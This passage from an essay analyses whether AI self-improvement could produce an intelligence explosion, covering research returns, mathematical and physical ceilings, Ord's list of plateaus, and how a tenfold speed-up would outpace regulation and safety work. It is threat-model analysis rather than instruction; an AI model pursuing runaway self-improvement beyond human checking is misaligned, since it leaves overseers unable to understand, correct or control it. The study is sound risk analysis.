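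Estimating r from these data requires converting loss into efficiency, which depends on the lowest loss any model could reach. OpenAI says it does not know this floor. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective computing power, which combines hardware and efficiency, removes 11% of the loss above the floor. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 then took about 35 times as much effective computing power if the floor is zero, but about 470,000 times as much if it is 0.6. The next step would be to subtract the growth in OpenAI's hardware and compare the remainder with the growth in its research effort, but the company has not published either figure.

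Earlier accelerations also had causes other than AI research by AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by the arrival of reasoning models. A new method can speed up progress for a time whatever the value of r. Pachocki nevertheless thinks AI could produce a sudden surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, by analogy with its sudden success in mathematics, though he acknowledges that AI research depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

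Better estimates of r would need data that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms have improved, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents that do research. The most informative test would be to give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. That would be expensive, but a company could use AI agents as the labour, or ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expected little gain from more researchers alone, experiments would be the bottleneck, and even a high r in the historical data would be a poor guide to what AI could achieve on a fixed stock of computers.

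## Known ceilings, and what they mean for an intelligence explosion

Research returns help determine how fast AI improves, but not how much improvement is possible. Even an accelerating self-improvement loop must slow if AI systems approach the best performance that mathematics and physics allow. Some of these limits are firm, but most either lie far above present technology or apply to something much narrower than AI research.

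### Is there a best possible optimiser?

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, shows that all optimisers are equally good in one sense. It covers searches through a finite set of options whose scores also come from a finite set. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to options, all methods that never test an option twice do equally well after any given number of tests. Suppose there are three options and each scores 0 or 1, which allows eight assignments. After two tests, every such method has found a 1 in six of the eight, even if it uses the first result to choose the second test.

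The theorem implies that no optimiser is best at everything. Some can still be better at the problems people actually have, because the theorem averages over every possible assignment of scores to options, and nearly all of these are noise. With a million options scoring 0 or 1, fewer than one assignment in 10³⁰ has a description more than 100 bits shorter than the full list of scores. Real problems have far more structure than that. Yampolskiy argues that the theorem rules out a universal search for better minds because we have no information to narrow the search, but designers can narrow it by starting from programs that already work.

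Some tasks have a known best performance. Suppose a program must put n items in order and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. The items could be in n! different orders, and c comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᶜ of them, so the program needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For a million items, that is about 18.49 million. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, needs at most 18.95 million, so even the most intelligent designer could not find a comparison-based method that cuts this worst case by more than 2.5%. Sorting can still get faster, because the bound limits only the number of comparisons. A program that sorts numbers by their digits makes no comparisons, and better chips speed up every method.

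A similar limit now applies to multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which is most of the work in running a neural network. The schoolbook method needs n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Bill Gasarch on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that Google DeepMind lowered the exponent to 2.37117 in August 2026 and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. In November OpenAI proved that the exponent can go no lower, because any method built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions.

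The proof does not cover methods that work directly on individual bits. A better exponent also does not guarantee a faster program at the input sizes people use. In October, thezvi noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody had yet found a case where the new method was faster in practice.

### Universal search and endless speed-ups

The closest thing to a best possible optimiser is universal search, which Leonid Levin described in 1973 for problems where a computer can check a proposed solution. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives each program of ℓ bits about 2^−ℓ of the time, and checks their outputs. If some program of ℓ bits can find and check a solution in time t, universal search takes at most about 2^ℓ × t. It is therefore as fast as the best program for the problem, up to a factor that does not depend on the size of the problem.

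That constant may be huge. If the best program is 100 bits long and takes a millisecond, universal search could take 4 × 10¹⁹ years, about three billion times the age of the universe. Levin's theorem therefore left room for improvement after 1973. Every faster program that anyone has since written for such a problem is better than universal search by only a constant factor, but a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ allows 100 doublings of speed.

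Other problems have no fastest program even in this loose sense. Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem shows that for some problems, given any program that takes T steps, there is another that takes at most log₂ T steps on all but finitely many inputs. The same is true of the faster program, and so on forever. On an input large enough for both speed-ups to apply, if the first program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, the second takes at most 1,000 and the third at most about 10.

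Blum's speed-up theorem is the nearest thing in mathematics to endless self-improvement, but it gives little support to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Blum constructed the problems specially so that every program for them could be sped up, and the speed-ups may begin only with inputs too large for any real computer. He later proved that no general procedure can turn a program into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs, so a self-improving system has no systematic way to find the faster programs, even though they exist.

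### Self-improvement by proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is optimal in another sense. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, code, goal and what is known about its surroundings. While one part of the machine works on its task, another looks for a proof that making a particular change to the code now would bring more expected reward than continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher itself. Since "continuing to search" includes every other change the machine might find later, Schmidhuber proved that each change is the best choice available, given the axioms.

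The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find such a proof. The machine would have to ignore a change that raised its score on every test if it could not prove that the change would help. Yampolskiy's list of limits on self-improvement includes another obstacle, Löb's theorem. A consistent system of axioms of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true, so the machine can't approve a successor with the same axioms just by trusting its proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided these limits on self-improvement by proof by testing its changes instead, but it was sometimes wrong about which changes helped.

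Yampolskiy also offers a short proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible, but it holds only if we ignore how long a program takes to solve a problem. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along. Once time counts, self-improvement is possible. A program that could solve a problem in a thousand years might instead spend a day writing a better program that solves it in an hour.

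A result by Matt Mahoney, which Yampolskiy also cites, has a similar weakness because it limits a program's information rather than its skill. If a program improves itself with no outside or random input, its nth version contains at most about log₂ n bits more information than the first, because anyone could recreate it by running the first version for n rounds. A million rounds therefore add only about 20 bits. Apart from random noise, AlphaZero's training added almost no information in this sense to the rules of chess and the training code, yet it turned random play into superhuman play.

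### Two discoveries about optimisation

These theorems are too general to show how much the optimisers people use can still improve. Two AI results from late 2026 show this for particular problems, but they support opposite conclusions.

One example concerns linear programming, the problem of making the best use of limited resources when every rule is a weighted sum. A bakery with 100 kg of flour and 40 hours of oven time might use it to find the most profitable mix of bread and cake. George Dantzig's simplex method solves such problems by moving from corner to corner of the region of allowed answers. It is still among the most widely used tools nearly 80 years after its invention, according to Quanta Magazine (2025).

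Even after so much study, all the known efficient algorithms for linear programs could need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. Nobody knew whether a "strongly polynomial" algorithm existed, one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables and constraints, however long the numbers are. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (2024) gave one only for problems with at most two non-zero entries in each row or each column of the constraint matrix. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that OpenAI released one for all linear programs on 24 November 2026.

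The same release included a result that limits the simplex method. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that the classic version can be efficient in every case only if a fairly short path of edges always joins any two corners of the shape defined by the constraints. OpenAI constructed shapes without such paths, though the smallest has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. Working versions of the method also shift the constraints slightly, and Huiberts had already helped to prove that this makes the method efficient. The limit therefore applied only to one way of using the method, and the problem itself had a better solution that nobody had found.

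The new algorithm guarantees that the number of steps grows slowly even in the worst case. It is less clear how much this will help in practice, because the simplex method already runs fast on the problems people use it for.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October, sets a much firmer limit. Consider a network of points joined by links, and the task of splitting the points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A random split cuts half the links on average. An algorithm from 1995 guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number, using an extension of linear programming called semidefinite programming. In three decades nobody found an efficient algorithm with a better guarantee, but researchers had ruled out only guarantees above 94.1%, and even that assumed that P is not equal to NP. (P equals NP if every problem whose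 solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.)

The proof closes the gap by showing that no efficient algorithm for the network problem can guarantee more than 87.8% unless P equals NP. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that for a whole range of problems, even slightly improving on semidefinite programming is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The P versus NP question is still open, and Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the October results brought it no closer to an answer.

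An AI system would face this limit however intelligent it became, but the limit covers only guarantees for every possible network. An intelligent system can notice structure that makes a particular case easy. For example, if the points are workers and jobs, and each link joins a worker to a job, putting the workers in one group and the jobs in the other cuts every link. Yampolskiy therefore goes too far in arguing that, if P differs from NP, better solutions to some classes of problem will come only from more hardware, not from higher intelligence. AI researchers, human or artificial, also don't need the best answer to every conceivable design problem.

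Limits that people assume without proof are less reliable. Hundreds of papers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that some problems are too hard to solve quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI disproved it a few weeks after the first release. Breaking an assumed limit can also have almost no practical benefit. Since the 1960s, nobody had found a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps. The new method takes about n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps, though Aaronson is not sure of the exact number of nines. Even for numbers with a trillion trillion digits, it saves less than one step in a trillion.

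### Physical limits in doublings

Hardware has limits too. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 700 watts to perform around 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, which would leave room for 28 doublings of efficiency. If each operation has to erase 1,000 bits, there is room for only 18 doublings.

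Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to computation as such. A reversible computer, which could undo each of its steps, might in principle use less energy, although nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

Seth Lloyd calculated a more distant limit in 2000. Under quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If a computer could use all the energy in one kilogram of matter, it would perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. This is more than 10³⁵ times as many as an H100 performs, though the comparison is rough because the operations differ in kind. The matter would be at hundreds of millions of degrees, so although the limit rules out any faster one-kilogram computer, it is no guide to what engineers could build.

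Such factors look smaller when expressed as doublings. A factor of ten billion is only about 33.

| Room for improvement | Doublings | Time at one doubling a year | Time at one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 10 years | 10 months |
| 1 million-fold | 20 | 20 years | 20 months |
| 10 billion-fold | 33 | 33 years | 2.8 years |
| Lloyd's limit, over 10³⁵-fold | 119 | 119 years | 10 years |

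Doubling computing power does not double capability, however it is measured. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues used, each doubling of training compute added about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If that held for another 33 doublings, they would add about 150 points, roughly nine times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That would be an enormous change, but there is no evidence that the trend would hold that far.

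### Ord's list of ceilings

An AI system might stop improving long before it reached any of these physical limits. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists six kinds of ceiling. The table starts with those a system might meet first and adds what could raise each one.

| Ceiling | Why improvement might stop there | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| The starting AI | Its own limitations prevent it from going further | People repair or replace it |
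| Training data | The data lack information about many subjects, especially context and knowledge that people can't put into words | Experiments and practical experience |
| The type of algorithm | Even the best neural network may make poor use of its computing power | A different type of algorithm |
| The type of hardware | Even the best silicon chip may be far below the physical limits | Other materials or designs |
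| Resources | Even perfect algorithms and hardware need energy and matter | Expansion into space |
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, can lose an unfair game and can't predict every chaotic system | Nothing |

Expansion into space would raise the resource ceiling only slowly. The Sun gives off about 10¹⁴ times as much power as the world uses in electricity, which is 47 doublings. After that, Ord notes, resources would grow cubically, because even at the speed of light the volume within reach grows as the cube of time. Each doubling would then take 26% longer than the one before.

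Ord criticises the habit of assuming that an intelligence explosion would end only at the last of these ceilings, with an AI that is practically omniscient or perfectly rational. If it ended at a lower one, the AI could be very capable and still have large gaps in its abilities. Many recent gains have come from training on tasks that a program can mark, so performance might level off on tasks that a program can't mark. An AI system could then use computing power extraordinarily efficiently but still be worse than people at some kinds of work. Explosions that started from different systems might also end at different levels.

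Capability can grow steadily for a long time and still be very close to a ceiling. One of the equations Ord uses for levelling off is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where A is capability, K is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. The percentage growth rate is then k(1 − A/K). If A starts at 1 and K is ten billion, the growth rate has fallen by only about a tenth after 30 doublings, but A can double only about three more times.

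### Four places where improvement could end

People who disagree about an intelligence explosion are often arguing about different outcomes. Four possibilities cover most of the debate.

| Outcome | Main arguments for it | Main arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| An early stall, before AI can do research without people | The record since EURISKO, loss of useful variation, low research returns | Recent acceleration in AI research |
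| A plateau modestly above human level | Limits on training data, slow experiments, tasks that nobody can mark reliably | AlphaZero, and Chalmers's doubt that evolution stopped just short of a limit |
| A plateau far above human level | The distance to physical limits, and the advantages of copying and speed | Research returns may fall too low before AI gets there |
| No plateau | Growth equations without a ceiling, Blum's theorem | Finite energy and matter |

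Of these outcomes, only an early stall clearly rules out an intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy suggests two further ways such a stall could happen. A system that becomes more complex as it improves might need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself, so it could lose the ability to redesign itself. Small errors might also accumulate from one version to the next, as harmful mutations do, until the system breaks down. But people have improved neural networks for years without fully understanding them, so progress evidently does not require complete self-understanding. Accumulated errors are a more serious problem if no test detects them.

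A plateau modestly above human level would allow at most a short explosion, but its effects could still be large. Suppose AI systems never became better researchers than the best people, but a company could run 100,000 copies at ten times human speed. Those copies would do a million person-years of work each year. This outcome would be easier to manage than a much higher plateau, because people could understand and check more of what the systems did.

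The case for a plateau far above human level is that people are unlikely to be near the limit. Human brains run on about 20 watts and have to fit through a birth canal, while data centres have neither restriction. Programs have far surpassed the best human players at chess and Go, so at least some fields had a lot of room for improvement above human level. These results don't show how much room there is in running a company or persuading people, where self-play can't determine who was right.

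Physical limits are strong evidence against endless improvement, at least in abilities that need energy and matter, but few people who worry about an intelligence explosion expect it. Chalmers's argument needs only enough generations to reach AI++, and Ord expects growth to level off eventually. Proving that improvement must stop somewhere therefore rules out only endless improvement. If capability doubled every month, it could still rise about a thousandfold in ten months before levelling off.

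A high ceiling does not imply a fast explosion, because the speed also depends on research returns, r. Suppose AI software could become ten billion times more efficient, which is about 33 doublings, and the first doubling took a year. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, with no loss from duplicated work, they would reach this ceiling in about nine years with r at 1.2, but in about 1,600 years with r at 0.8.

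Matrix multiplication is a real example of this difference. Between 1990 and August 2026, researchers reduced the exponent only from about 2.376 to 2.371. OpenAI's model then reached 2.25 using what Aaronson calls a completely different approach. This improvement had been possible all along, but researchers achieved little of it in 36 years. Such breakthroughs are patchy, however. In the same release, the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, according to Computational Complexity.

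### Ten times faster on the same curve

Even if the curve of progress kept its shape, a decade of progress would take one year with the tenfold speed-up that Ord considers, and five years with the twofold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic.

Ord gives several reasons why a tenfold speed-up would still be risky. It would probably help the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research and careful decisions by companies and governments. A law that took two years to pass would take effect after 20 years of progress at the old pace. If a company released a model every four months, each would be more than three years of such progress ahead of the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the problems of intermediate models. A rival three months behind the leader would trail by two and a half years of progress at the old pace, which could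 let one company or country pull far ahead.

A ceiling would limit how long an intelligence explosion could last, but not how disruptive it would be in the meantime. If only ten years of progress remained at the old pace, a tenfold speed-up would compress it into one year, and people would have a tenth of the time to adapt to the same changes.
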